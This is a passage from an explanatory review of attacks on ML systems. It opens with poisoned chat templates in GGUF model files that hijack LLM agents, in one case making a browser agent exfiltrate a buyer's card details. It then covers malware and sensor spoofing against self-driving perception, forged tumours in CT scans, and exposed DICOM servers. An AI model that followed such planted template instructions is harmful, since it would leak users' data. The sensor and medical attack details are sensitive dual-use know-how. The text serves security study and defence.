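| Attacker's action carried out on AgentDojo, GPT-OSS-20B | under 1% | 69% |
| The same, Mistral-8B | under 1% | 61% |
| The same, Qwen3-8B | under 1% | 19% |

In most of its failures, Qwen3-8B focused on the user's task or reached its token limit while reasoning, so the researchers don't credit its lower rate to better safety. In a separate demonstration, a browser agent running a poisoned model sent the buyer's card details to the attacker in all four trials and then completed the purchase normally.

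Defences against prompt injection did little. On the Agent Security Bench, the most effective defence cut the attack's success rate against a Mistral-8B agent from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 100% in tests on nine models. Its task was easier, because the hidden instruction only required the model to give a certain label to any sentence containing a trigger. All these rates apply once the trigger has appeared, so the harm in practice would depend on how often users happen to type it.

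Hugging Face's scanners look for malicious code, not instructions to a model, and they flagged none of the poisoned files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. Wang and colleagues had a language model review templates, and it caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones. Reading the template on the website isn't reliable either. Fogel found that Hugging Face displayed only the template of the first file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean file first and poison the others. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was not a vulnerability. LM Studio, whose program loads templates automatically, said that users are responsible for choosing trusted models.

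There is no sign yet that attackers use the method. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined about 156,000 GGUF files for the software company Splunk, using data from January 2026, and found no malicious templates. He called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". But Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, so his scan may have missed most of them, including any poisoned files placed behind a clean one.

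Users can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's original developer published. This exposes any added instruction, but it also flags the many harmless changes companies make. Scanners can instead look for suspicious patterns, such as a template that searches the user's message for a particular phrase, though an attacker can disguise the phrase.

At an OWASP conference, Fogel (2026) presented a free scanner of this kind and proposed that templates carry their own hash and signature. Volunteers produce many of the GGUF files that people download, so users would still have to decide whose signatures to trust.

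## Malware between the sensor and the decision in vehicles and hospitals

An attacker can also change the data on its way to the model without touching the model's file, weights or settings. In the bank example, this would mean that malware replaces x and leaves f and g as the engineers built them. An attacker can do this at several points in self-driving cars and hospital scanners, because the data passes through a series of programs and cables before anyone acts on it.

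### From the camera to the brakes

A self-driving system typically turns sensor data into a driving decision in four steps:

1. The detector, a neural network, finds the vehicles and pedestrians in each camera frame and draws a box around each one.
2. The tracker matches the boxes in the new frame with those in earlier frames. This gives each object a path, from which the software calculates its speed and direction.
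3. Sensor fusion combines these paths with data from other sensors, such as LiDAR, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses.
4. The planner uses the combined picture to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

One false frame usually does little harm because the tracker and sensor fusion compensate for it. If a pedestrian disappears from a single frame, the tracker fills the gap from earlier frames, and the LiDAR may still detect the person. Jha, Cui and colleagues argue in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) that attacks on the detector alone therefore have little effect on a car's safety. Their own attack exploits the Kalman filter inside the tracker.

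A Kalman filter estimates where an object is by blending a prediction with a noisy measurement. The prediction p comes from the object's earlier path, and the measurement z comes from the detector's newest box. Each has a variance, which indicates how far off it tends to be: P for the prediction and R for the measurement. The filter computes

K = P / (P + R)

estimate = p + K · (z − p).

The gain K lies between 0 and 1. If the measurements are very noisy, K is close to 0 and the filter mostly keeps its prediction. If they are precise, K is close to 1 and the filter mostly follows the measurement.

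The filter treats measurement errors as random with an average of zero, so that errors to the left and right cancel out over time, but malware can supply errors that all point the same way. In a simplified example, a car is standing still in the lane ahead and both variances are 1 m², so the standard deviation is 1 m and K = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. In every frame, malware places the measurement 0.8 m to the right of the filter's prediction. The filter moves its estimate by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 m and uses the result as its next prediction. After 14 frames, the estimate is 14 × 0.4 = 5.6 m too far to the right, more than the width of a lane.

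Every measurement was within one standard deviation of the prediction, so none was unusual on its own. But the prediction drifted along with the measurements, and the last measurement was 6 m from the car's true position. With untampered measurements, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.7 m. Real filters also track speed and adjust the gain as they run, so the numbers would differ. Statistical tests can also detect errors that are consistently in the same direction.

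### Choosing the target and the moment

Jha and colleagues named their malware RoboTack. They assumed that the attacker knows the driving software's source code and can read and change the live feed of one camera. They based the assumption about the camera on a 2018 demonstration in which the security company Argus altered the unencrypted traffic of a car camera. They did not study how the malware would get into a particular car.

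RoboTack first targets the object closest to the car. It then applies fixed rules to select a false movement that contradicts what the object is doing, so that a car ahead in the same lane seems to leave the lane, or a parked car seems to pull out. Finally, it determines when to start and how many frames to alter.

The last choice depends on the car's safety margin, the distance it can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. A small neural network, trained on earlier simulated attacks, predicts the margin after a given number of altered frames. RoboTack starts only if a short attack would make the margin small enough. It then changes pixels in the camera image to shift the detector's box. When it is making a car seem to leave its lane, it keeps each shift within the normal noise of the Kalman filter.

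The researchers tested RoboTack in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, with two cameras and a LiDAR. In the scenarios below, they compared RoboTack with a version that started at a random moment and lasted for a random number of frames.

| What the malware made Apollo register | Frames altered (median) | Accidents, chosen timing | Accidents, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead leaves the lane | 65 | 32 of 185 (17.3%) | 2.8% |
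| Car ahead disappears | 48 | 32 of 101 (31.7%) | 4.4% |
| Crossing pedestrian moves out of the way | 32 | 116 of 138 (84.1%) | 3.5% |
| Crossing pedestrian disappears | 14 | 119 of 144 (82.6%) | 10.4% |
| All four | | 299 of 568 (52.6%) | 29 of 568 (5.1%) |

The paper's headline comparison sets accidents in 52.6% of runs against none for random attacks. Those random attacks randomized the target and the false movement as well as the timing, and the researchers ran them only 131 times, in a different scenario with more traffic. The last column of the table is a fairer baseline because it changes only the timing. Against that baseline, choosing when to attack made accidents about ten times as common.

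A third count covers 851 runs and includes two more scenarios, in which a parked car or a roadside pedestrian seemed to move into the lane. These two scenarios could not end in an accident because the lane was empty. RoboTack forced Apollo into emergency braking in 640 of the 851 runs (75.2%), compared with 3 of the 131 random attacks (2.3%).

Across both kinds of attack, 83% of the runs with a crossing pedestrian ended in an accident, compared with 22% of those with a car ahead. Apollo's LiDAR software recognised cars at a distance where it still missed pedestrians, so the camera was the only source of data on a distant pedestrian and nothing contradicted the false image. At 15 frames a second, 14 altered frames last just under a second.

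Jha and colleagues counted a run as an accident if the safety margin fell below 4 m, because the simulator stopped whenever the car came that close to an obstacle. Some of these might have been near misses on a real road. They also trained the timing network on simulations of the same driving software, so the attack may be less accurate against a car that behaves differently. Apollo has changed since 2020, so the percentages are weak evidence about self-driving cars today. Timing probably still matters, because its importance comes from how cars brake and not from a flaw in one program.

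### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, while a human driver supervises. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2025, first posted in 2023), Zhou, Chen and colleagues attacked the cruise control in OpenPilot, open-source driving software that owners can add to more than 250 car models.

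Their malware, which they installed through a malicious software update, changes pixels in a small area of the image around the vehicle ahead. OpenPilot then overestimates the distance and speeds up. The malware follows a simpler timing rule than RoboTack's, acting only when the car is within two or three seconds of the vehicle ahead and moving faster than it. As the vehicle ahead grows larger in the image, the malware moves and resizes the altered area and keeps improving it from frame to frame.

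In the simulations, the car approached a slower vehicle on a highway at 60 miles per hour (97 km/h). With no safety features, all 1,000 attacked runs ended in a collision. The same pixel changes made at random times caused collisions in 3.5% of runs, and random pixel changes made at the right time caused them in 0.7%.

The researchers then added a simulated driver, limits on acceleration, and automatic emergency braking. The result depended on which camera the emergency braking used.

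| Safety features | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Driver and acceleration limits | 82.6% |
| The same, plus emergency braking that uses the altered camera | 82.6% |
| The same, plus emergency braking with its own unaltered camera | 48.7% |

Emergency braking did not help when it relied on the false images, because it calculated the same false distance as the cruise control. When it had its own camera, it activated in every run, but too late in almost half of them, because the car had gradually gained speed and no longer had enough road left to stop.

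Zhou and colleagues also tried changing the acceleration command directly, which means tampering with y instead of x. Without emergency braking, this caused collisions in 81.9% of runs, about as often as changing the image. With emergency braking, the rate fell to 20.3%, because the camera images were unaltered and the brakes worked as intended. An attacker therefore benefits from altering the data at its source, since one change misleads every safety feature that uses the same sensor.

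The simulated driver braked 2.5 seconds after a warning or after noticing something wrong, such as unexpected acceleration, a very short gap to the vehicle ahead, or visible changes in the camera picture on the display. Making the driver more attentive to the picture helped only when the driver could notice very small changes. The collision rate stayed at 82.6% for a driver who needed an average pixel change of 2% or more, but fell to 20.4% at 1% and to zero at 0.5%. In a separate test, 30 volunteers could barely see the altered areas, so few real drivers would be that sensitive.

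The attack also worked on a real car, a 2020 Lexus running OpenPilot. With the car parked 10 to 50 m behind another vehicle, the altered images increased the estimated distance by 16.2 m on average. For a moving test, the researchers built a dummy car from plastic pipe, put a picture of a car's rear on it and pulled it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus slowed down and followed the dummy at a safe distance without the attack, but drove into it when the attack was active.

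The collision warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, less than the 2.5 seconds the researchers allow for a driver to react. A driver who was already watching the gap might brake sooner. The cruising speed was only 28 miles per hour (45 km/h). The researchers could not test closed systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, so the result applies only to OpenPilot.

### A trojan inside a LiDAR

RoboTack and the cruise-control malware both have to time their attacks themselves. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (June 2026), Hallyburton and Pajic showed that a trojan inside a LiDAR can instead stay inactive through normal driving until a person at the roadside sends it a brief coded light signal.

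The researchers installed the trojan with help from the sensor's manufacturer, Ouster, rather than by breaking in. Ouster supplied the LiDARs, and its engineers helped modify the firmware (the sensor's built-in software) in a closed test environment. The study therefore shows what such malware could do once installed, but provides no evidence that anyone has placed it in Ouster's products or could easily do so.

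A LiDAR sends out laser pulses and measures how long the reflections take to return. One pulse can produce two echoes, for example when part of it hits a railing and the rest hits the wall behind, and many sensors report both. The attacker's handheld light source creates false echoes in a pattern that encodes a sequence of four symbols. The sensor's normal processing turns the echoes into data. The trojan reads one symbol per rotation and compares the sequence with stored codes, each of which selects a different attack. A rotation takes about a tenth of a second, so the whole signal takes roughly 0.4 seconds.

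The light only activates the trojan. The trojan changes the point cloud, the set of 3D points that the LiDAR sends to the driving software, inside the sensor after it has processed the echoes. An attacker who jams or spoofs a LiDAR from outside, by contrast, usually has to keep a beam on the sensor for as long as the effect should last.

Hallyburton and Pajic activated the trojan under these conditions:

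- Indoors, the signal worked at about 150 feet (46 m), both directly and after bouncing off walls or ceilings. It also worked between different floors of a stairwell.
- Outdoors, it worked at about 200 and 300 feet (61 and 91 m) with the sensor standing still.
- From the roadside, it worked on a sensor mounted on a passing car at speeds of up to about 35 miles per hour (56 km/h).

They report that activation eventually succeeded under every condition they list, but they selected these examples from a larger set of trials and give no success rate. One attempt through the window of a commercial building failed. In the outdoor driving tests, ambient light occasionally set off the trojan. That would be a serious drawback for an attacker, because an unexplained fault could lead someone to inspect the sensor. A longer code would make accidental activation rarer but take longer to send.

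The researchers then put the modified LiDAR on an autonomous vehicle already in service, which they call a tactical vehicle. It ran its normal driving software, with no changes, and also had working cameras. From about 100 feet (30 m) away, they activated three attacks:

| What the trojan did | What the vehicle did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Put the LiDAR into an error state, so that it sent no data | Made an emergency stop on a clear road | Fail-safe |
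| Added false, person-like objects in front of the vehicle | Swerved to avoid them and eventually abandoned its mission | Fail-safe |
| Removed the points that came from a traffic barrel | Drove into the barrel | Fail-dangerous |

The researchers demonstrated each attack once, under supervision, so the results show that these failures are possible but not how reliably an attacker could cause them. They also withheld the video of the vehicle tests because of an agreement with a partner.

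The third attack is the most worrying because the vehicle had no sign of a fault. The vehicle stopped when the LiDAR data stopped, but its software had no comparable response when the LiDAR kept sending well-formed data with one obstacle missing. The cameras had a clear view of the barrel. Hallyburton and Pajic did not examine how the software combines data from its sensors, but they think it relies mainly on LiDAR to locate nearby obstacles.

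To test the false people separately, they trained a detector on ordinary LiDAR recordings of people and ran it on two recordings of the attack. In the first, it classified the false object as a person in every frame where the object was walking. In the second, it did so in 6,148 of 8,006 frames (77%). The spacing of the false points also matched that of points on real people in the scene, so a filter that checks only point density would not have removed them. The researchers expect malware could also imitate other properties, such as reflectance. They didn't test any defence designed to detect this kind of tampering.

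### Signed firmware and second sensors

The usual protection against altered firmware is a signature that the sensor checks when it starts. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that a trojan passes this check if a supplier's employee adds it before the manufacturer signs the firmware. Signatures also often don't cover calibration tables and settings that technicians can change later. The researchers recommend independent firmware audits and attestation. Attestation would expose changes made to firmware after approval, but not a trojan already in the approved version.

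Signing the sensor's data would reveal changes made on the cable, one of the routes Jha and colleagues describe for their camera attack. It would not reveal the LiDAR trojan, which alters the point cloud before the sensor could sign it.

The other obvious protection is a second, independent sensor, but the planner then needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Stopping whenever either sensor reports an obstacle prevents malware in one sensor from hiding a barrel, but lets it halt the vehicle by reporting a false one. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents these false stops, but lets the malware hide a real obstacle. Apollo and the tactical vehicle both combined a camera with a LiDAR, and in both cases false data from one sensor was enough to cause an accident. The clearest evidence that independence helps comes from the cruise-control study, where a separate camera for emergency braking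 reduced the collision rate from 82.6% to 48.7%.

### Adding and removing tumours in hospital scans

Hospital scans also pass through several computers before diagnosis. A CT scanner takes hundreds of X-ray slices that together form a 3D image of the body. The scanner's workstation sends them to a central archive, and radiologists retrieve and interpret them, sometimes with the help of AI screening software. Malware could alter a scan on the workstation, on the network, in the archive or on the radiologist's computer.

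In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues were the first to automate this for 3D scans. They list motives such as frightening a political candidate into withdrawing, sabotaging research and demanding money to reveal which scans are false. Insurance fraud is perhaps the most plausible motive, since a patient who adds an injury to their own scan knows which payment depends on it and harms nobody physically.

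Their method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to generate realistic images by competing with a second that learns to tell them from real ones. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks out its centre. The network fills in the centre to match the surrounding tissue, and the software blends the cube back into the scan. The researchers trained one network to add signs of cancer, using lung nodules of at least 10 mm, which are often cancerous, and another to remove them, using harmless nodules of less than 3 mm. Each took 26 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

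With a hospital's permission, the researchers tested whether an attacker could reach real scans on its network. They placed a small computer on the cable between a CT scanner and the archive. Installing it took 30 seconds once they were in the room. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The scanner sent the images twice, once without encryption and once over a TLS connection whose contents, to the researchers' surprise, were also readable. The archive software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that hospitals do not usually encrypt this traffic.

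Three radiologists then examined 80 lung scans without knowing that 60 of them were false. The researchers also ran the scans through a screening model that had won a 2017 competition for detecting lung cancer.

| Reader | Added cancers diagnosed as real | Patients with removed cancers declared healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Radiologist with 5 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
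| Radiologist with 7 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Screening software | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Both the radiologists and the software were accurate on the 20 unaltered scans. The radiologists made one mistake in 60 diagnoses, and the software made none. The radiologists thought that a third of the patients whose scans had cancer added needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. The paper's introduction says the software misdiagnosed every altered scan, but according to the paper's results, it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours the researchers had tried to remove from the scans.

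In a second test, the researchers told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the false and missing tumours in 20 new scans. The warning helped with added cancers but hardly at all with removed ones. The paper's introduction gives the attack's success rate after the warning as 60% for added cancers and 87% for removed ones, while its results section gives 70% and 90%. These figures are rough because the test included only five scans of each kind. The radiologists also mistook some real tumours for false ones and had little confidence in their answers. Mirsky and colleagues did not run the screening software in this test.

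The forgeries were far less convincing when the researchers used a simpler method, in which software pasted copies of real tumours into healthy scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten of these forgeries but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

Both tests left out much of normal medical practice. The radiologists could not compare the image with the patient's earlier scans, symptoms or blood tests. Such information could expose a fake tumour before a surgeon operates. It is less likely to reveal that a real one was erased from the scan, because a clean scan gives doctors a reason to stop looking.

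### Newer tools for altering medical images

Mirsky and colleagues had to design and train their own networks, but a convincing edit now requires much less work. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits chest X-rays by combining parts of two existing image models, with no further training. Radiologists checked the results. Its developers wanted to test whether AI systems that read X-rays rely on misleading shortcuts. *MedForge* (2026), a study of how to detect such forgeries, used image-editing models to add or remove signs of disease in response to written instructions.

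A study published in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026 tested whether radiologists could recognise entirely artificial X-rays. The journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarises it in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them real and half generated by AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that only seven noticed the artificial images before the researchers mentioned them. Once they knew, the radiologists classified about 75% of the images correctly in a set made with ChatGPT and 70% in a set made with a specialised chest X-ray model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy did not vary with experience.

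Four general-purpose AI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) did about as well as the radiologists, with accuracies between 57% and 85% on the first set and between 52% and 89% on the second. These figures do not cover the models of late 2026.

The study differs from the CT-GAN experiment in two ways. Its false images were entirely artificial, and RSNA lists giveaways such as overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines. A real scan with one altered spot has few of these because most of the image is genuine. The radiologists also had to judge whether an image was real, rather than diagnose the patient.

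Detection software has the same gap. *CTForensics* (2026) provides 75,990 CT images, drawn from ten generative models, for training and testing detectors of AI-generated scans. It works on single slices and leaves complete 3D scans to future work. Radiologists, however, diagnose from the whole scan, and an added tumour has to look consistent from one slice to the next.

### Imaging servers on the open internet

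An attacker may not need to get into a hospital's network if its image archive is reachable from the internet. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) searched the internet in January 2026 for servers that use DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. They found 6,646 addresses that seemed to belong to such servers and discarded 2,625 (39%) as decoys or other false signals. Of the remaining 4,021, only 42 refused the researchers' connection. The other 3,979 accepted it without a password or encryption, and 1,551 of those ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

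HIPAA Journal reports that the study described in Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* found 3,627 exposed servers in more than 100 countries, including 1,189 in the United States. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) counted more than 30 exposed systems in the United Kingdom. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 exposed servers with a quick search. The methods differ too much to show how fast the number has grown, but servers are clearly still exposed.

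An open server doesn't necessarily let a stranger alter its scans. DICOM has a command for uploading images, and Yaben and colleagues assume that a server that accepts anonymous connections will often accept anonymous uploads too. For ethical reasons, they sent only a harmless test message and did not try to upload anything. They could not always tell who ran the servers, so some may hold no patient data. After they warned the operators, fewer than 5% of the servers became noticeably safer, possibly by coincidence.

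In *DICOMHawk*, Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues (2026) ran decoy servers with realistic patient records for 424 days, in a university network and at two cloud sites, to look for attackers. They recorded 67 attacks aimed at medical systems, from 15 internet addresses. Forty were attempts to log in to the decoys' web page, 26 were searches for patient records, and one was an attempt to retrieve a scan. More than half of the searches came from a single university address and were probably research. Nobody uploaded an image, so the decoys recorded no tampering.

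This result is weak evidence that tampering is rare. The decoys lost part of their data in November and December 2025, and none was in a real hospital. Someone who wants to change a particular patient's scan has no reason to visit a decoy. The result does fit the malware incidents in model files and packages, where attackers could have altered outputs but stole data instead.

Hospitals could detect altered scans with digital signatures, which the DICOM format already supports. The scanner would sign each scan, and the radiologist's viewing program would check the signature. Mirsky and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had seen archive software with this feature but no hospital that used it. They also advised hospitals to encrypt traffic between their own machines, using proper certificates, to protect against devices like the one they had put on the cable. Older scanners may not support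 either measure, and neither would stop malware on the scanner's own workstation.

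## Jamming and interference against cameras, LiDAR and radar

An attacker who can't install malware in a vehicle may still be able to change the model's input from outside, by aiming light, radio waves or sound at a sensor.

Interference can remove data, corrupt it or add data about things that don't exist:

| Sensor | Lost data | Corrupted data | Invented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | An object's points vanish | Distances shift by several centimetres | A wall appears on an empty road |
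| Camera | Bright light washes out part of the image | Colours change or the image blurs | An object appears in the image |
| Radar | Noise hides a vehicle's echo | A vehicle's distance or angle shifts | A false vehicle appears |

### How false light misleads a LiDAR

A LiDAR calculates the distance to an object from the time its laser pulse takes to return:

d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between pulse and echo. The formula divides by two because the light travels there and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds (ns) means that the object is 30 m away. If the LiDAR instead accepts a false pulse that arrives 100 ns later, it reports 45 m, an error of 15 m.

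An attacker who knows where the LiDAR is pointing at each moment can time false pulses to draw a chosen shape, such as a wall, or to erase a real object. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes erasing objects with false echoes that seem to come from closer than the sensor's minimum range. The LiDAR keeps these instead of the weaker real echoes, then discards them as too close, so the object is missing from the point cloud.

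Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats this kind of synchronisation. Cruder attacks don't need to synchronise. A bright continuous laser can saturate the receiver, pushing its output to the maximum so that a real echo no longer stands out. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine LiDAR models and introduced high-frequency removal, an attack that fires pulses at a much higher rate than the LiDAR does. Almost every measurement picks up a false echo at a random distance, which scatters the points that should outline a pedestrian, so the detector misses the pedestrian.

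*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the jammed point cloud as close to random noise, with too little structure left to recover the scene from the points alone. Researchers usually classify high-frequency removal as spoofing because the LiDAR accepts the false pulses, but its effect is closer to jamming.

Some LiDARs also use pulse fingerprinting. They send two pulses per measurement with a varying gap between them, and accept an echo only if the gap matches. Manufacturers added this to stop LiDARs from disturbing one another, but it also rejects most attack pulses. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), estimate the attacker's chance of matching the gap as

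min(1, T_α / T_A),

where T_α is the error in the gap that the LiDAR tolerates and T_A is the time between attack pulses. If the pulses are four times as far apart as the tolerance, about a quarter of them match by luck. Faster pulses match more often, but they also overheat the attacker's laser and weaken it. The researchers got around this by pulsing fast only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. Against two LiDARs with fingerprinting, this adaptive attack removed 96% and 100% of the points in the target area, compared with about 20% at most for the ordinary version.

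Manufacturers can't easily make the fingerprint much more complex. Extra pulses would expose people's eyes to more laser light, or shorten the LiDAR's range if they shared the same total power.

### Laser attacks on a car at 60 km/h

Earlier laser experiments had reached at most 15 m, against targets moving no faster than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended this to 110 m and 60 km/h on a private test road. They put their device beside the road, and a pedestrian stood 10 m in front of it, also beside the lane. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards them. The device tracked the LiDAR automatically and had to aim precisely, because an error of one degree misses by about 1.7 m at 100 m.

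The table gives the attack's success rate at 60 km/h, from four runs per LiDAR. It also gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Ordinary attack, Livox Horizon | Missed anyway | Adaptive attack, Hesai AT128 | Missed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
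| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The ordinary attack clearly worked. At 60 km/h, a car needs about 20 m to stop once it starts braking, and it travels another 8 m for every half second of delay. A car that first detects a pedestrian in its lane from 20 m away would therefore probably hit them.

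The evidence for the adaptive attack is weaker. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. Closer than 10 m, the attack's reported success rate was lower than the detector's normal miss rate. The researchers attribute the attack's decline at short range to their device sometimes failing to pick up the LiDAR's pulses. But a detector that so often misses a pedestrian under normal conditions is a poor test of any attack. The results beyond 50 m, where the detector normally worked perfectly, are more convincing.

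In another test, the researchers made a false wall appear in front of the car. At 20 to 30 m, it averaged about 1,000 points. This worked on an older LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern, and random timing would have prevented it.

The device cost about $2,300, and the researchers also used roughly $11,000 of laboratory instruments and computing equipment. The device could only turn from side to side, so they had to know the height of the car's LiDAR and needed a flat, straight road.

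### Electromagnetic interference inside a LiDAR

Radio waves can disturb a LiDAR without imitating its light, because the wires and circuits inside it act as small antennas. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, tested this on five commercial LiDARs and produced four effects:

- **Shifted distances.** Interference in the receiver changes the apparent time of an echo's peak. This moved points by up to about 10 cm on four of the LiDARs.
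- **Removed points.** All five LiDARs lost points, two of them their entire point cloud.
- **Shutdown.** Two older LiDARs switched off and stayed off until somebody restarted them.
- **False points.** The researchers added more than 16,000 points to one LiDAR's point cloud, and drew the shape of a pedestrian with two of the LiDARs.

Points disappeared for two reasons. The interference saturated the receiver at some frequencies and disturbed the LiDAR's self-monitoring sensors at others. A temperature reading that should have been about 40°C jumped between −200°C and 150°C, which probably caused the LiDAR to register a fault and discard its measurements. The researchers distinguished the two causes by slowly reducing the power of the interference. The points returned gradually when saturation was the cause, and all at once when the LiDAR stopped detecting a fault.

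The shutdowns probably also came from this self-monitoring. Interference with the motor's rotation sensor made one LiDAR report that its speed had fallen from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute. Shutting down is a sensible protection, because a laser that stopped turning and kept firing at one spot could injure someone's eyes, but it also lets an attacker switch the sensor off.

The small shifts in distance did little harm. In simulations on recorded traffic scenes, five detectors kept more than 92% of their normal accuracy when distances were off by up to 10 cm. Removing points was more effective. With a stationary LiDAR, the researchers could hide a car from any angle within 1.5 m, and from up to 5.5 m away when the antenna was nearly in line with the car. The antenna needed much less precise aim than a laser, and at 1 m it could be off by up to 35° horizontally or 40° vertically.

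They then tested the attack on a LiDAR mounted on a car moving at less than 10 km/h. The detector missed the target in 436 of 500 frames (87.2%) when the attacker followed the car, and in 167 of 200 (83.5%) when the attacker waited beside a bend, within 4 m. These frames came from only ten runs, and frames from the same run resemble each other, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if the frames were independent. The target was the attacker's own car, so the test doesn't show that a moving vehicle would miss a separate obstacle.

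Jin and colleagues used a 50-watt amplifier. Their main signal generator and amplifier cost about $52,000, but a $168 set of parts produced every effect except the false points. The short range therefore limits this attack more than its cost does. The antenna had to be within 30 to 50 cm of a LiDAR to shut it down, which would be possible at a red light but conspicuous.

### Interference with cameras

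A camera's image sensor measures how much light falls on each pixel. A small filter over each pixel lets through only red, green or blue light, in a pattern that alternates from row to row. The camera sends the image one row at a time, and software uses the known pattern to work out each pixel's full colour.

Electromagnetic interference can make the receiving software lose a row of pixels from a camera image. The next row takes its place, and the software applies the wrong colour pattern to it, for example by treating green values as red. This leaves coloured strips in the image that can hide a motorcycle or change how a traffic light looks.

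Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, simulated these strips on 10,000 driving images. They tested three models using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Across different weather, roads and times of day, the models scored 0.74–0.84 on unaltered images. With 13 to 20 strips, scores fell to 0.21–0.38 and were lowest on highways. The models were better at recognising the drivable part of the road, where scores fell from 0.87–0.93 to 0.76–0.81. A car with such a camera might therefore still follow the road but miss many of the vehicles on it.

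Liao and colleagues checked the simulation against 300 images from a real attack. Twelve detectors lost similar amounts of accuracy on the simulated and real images, with no statistically significant difference. This supports the simulation but doesn't prove it is accurate, because the researchers had copied the number and position of the strips from the real images. The comparison also doesn't show how often an attacker could produce 13 or more strips in a moving car's camera.

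Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, used real interference and found a different effect. Semi-transparent bands of red, green and blue appeared across the picture without any loss of rows. They think the signal affected the pixels directly. A check for missing or damaged data would not detect this, because the camera correctly sends an image that is already wrong.

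They photographed 93 street scenes with and without interference and tested six detectors. Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, fell most for the four small YOLO models, which are designed for speed:

| Detector | Recall without interference | Recall with interference |
|---|---|---|
| yolo5nu | 71.9% | 51.3% |
| yolo8n | 75.0% | 55.5% |
| yolo10n | 77.4% | 60.7% |
| yolo11n | 70.9% | 55.0% |
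| DETR | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% | 73.5% |

The choice of detector therefore made a large difference. But this was a laboratory test in which a small hobbyist camera filmed the scenes from a screen. The antenna was about 5 cm from the camera's cable, and a car's metal body and shielding could make the same attack much harder.

Interference can also make nonexistent objects appear in sensor data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attackers controlled individual pixels in CCD sensors, a type still common in science and industry. The CMOS sensors in most other cameras are harder to control this precisely.

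Sound can blur the image from a camera that has a stabiliser, which uses a motion sensor to detect shaking and compensate for it. Sound at a suitable pitch makes a tiny part inside the sensor vibrate, so the stabiliser corrects for movement that isn't happening. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, explain that this requires a nearby, carefully aimed source, and that background noise or how the sensor is mounted can weaken the effect. They also describe an experiment in which a detector worked normally when shown a printed pattern but made mistakes when sound blurred the image as well.

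A strong light or laser can temporarily blind a camera by saturating its pixels, which then can't record differences in brightness. Researchers have also used lasers to change the colour a camera records for a traffic light. Aiming at a camera on a moving vehicle is difficult, and nearby objects are harder to hide because they fill more of the image.

### Jamming and false targets in radar

Car radars send out radio waves and measure the distance, speed and direction of objects from their echoes. Most use a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference f gives the distance:

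d = cf/(2S),

where S is how fast the frequency rises. If it rises by 30 megahertz (MHz) per microsecond, an object 50 m away gives a difference of 10 MHz. A false echo that arrives 100 ns later raises the difference to 13 MHz, and the radar places the object at 65 m. The delay adds 15 m, just as it does for a LiDAR.

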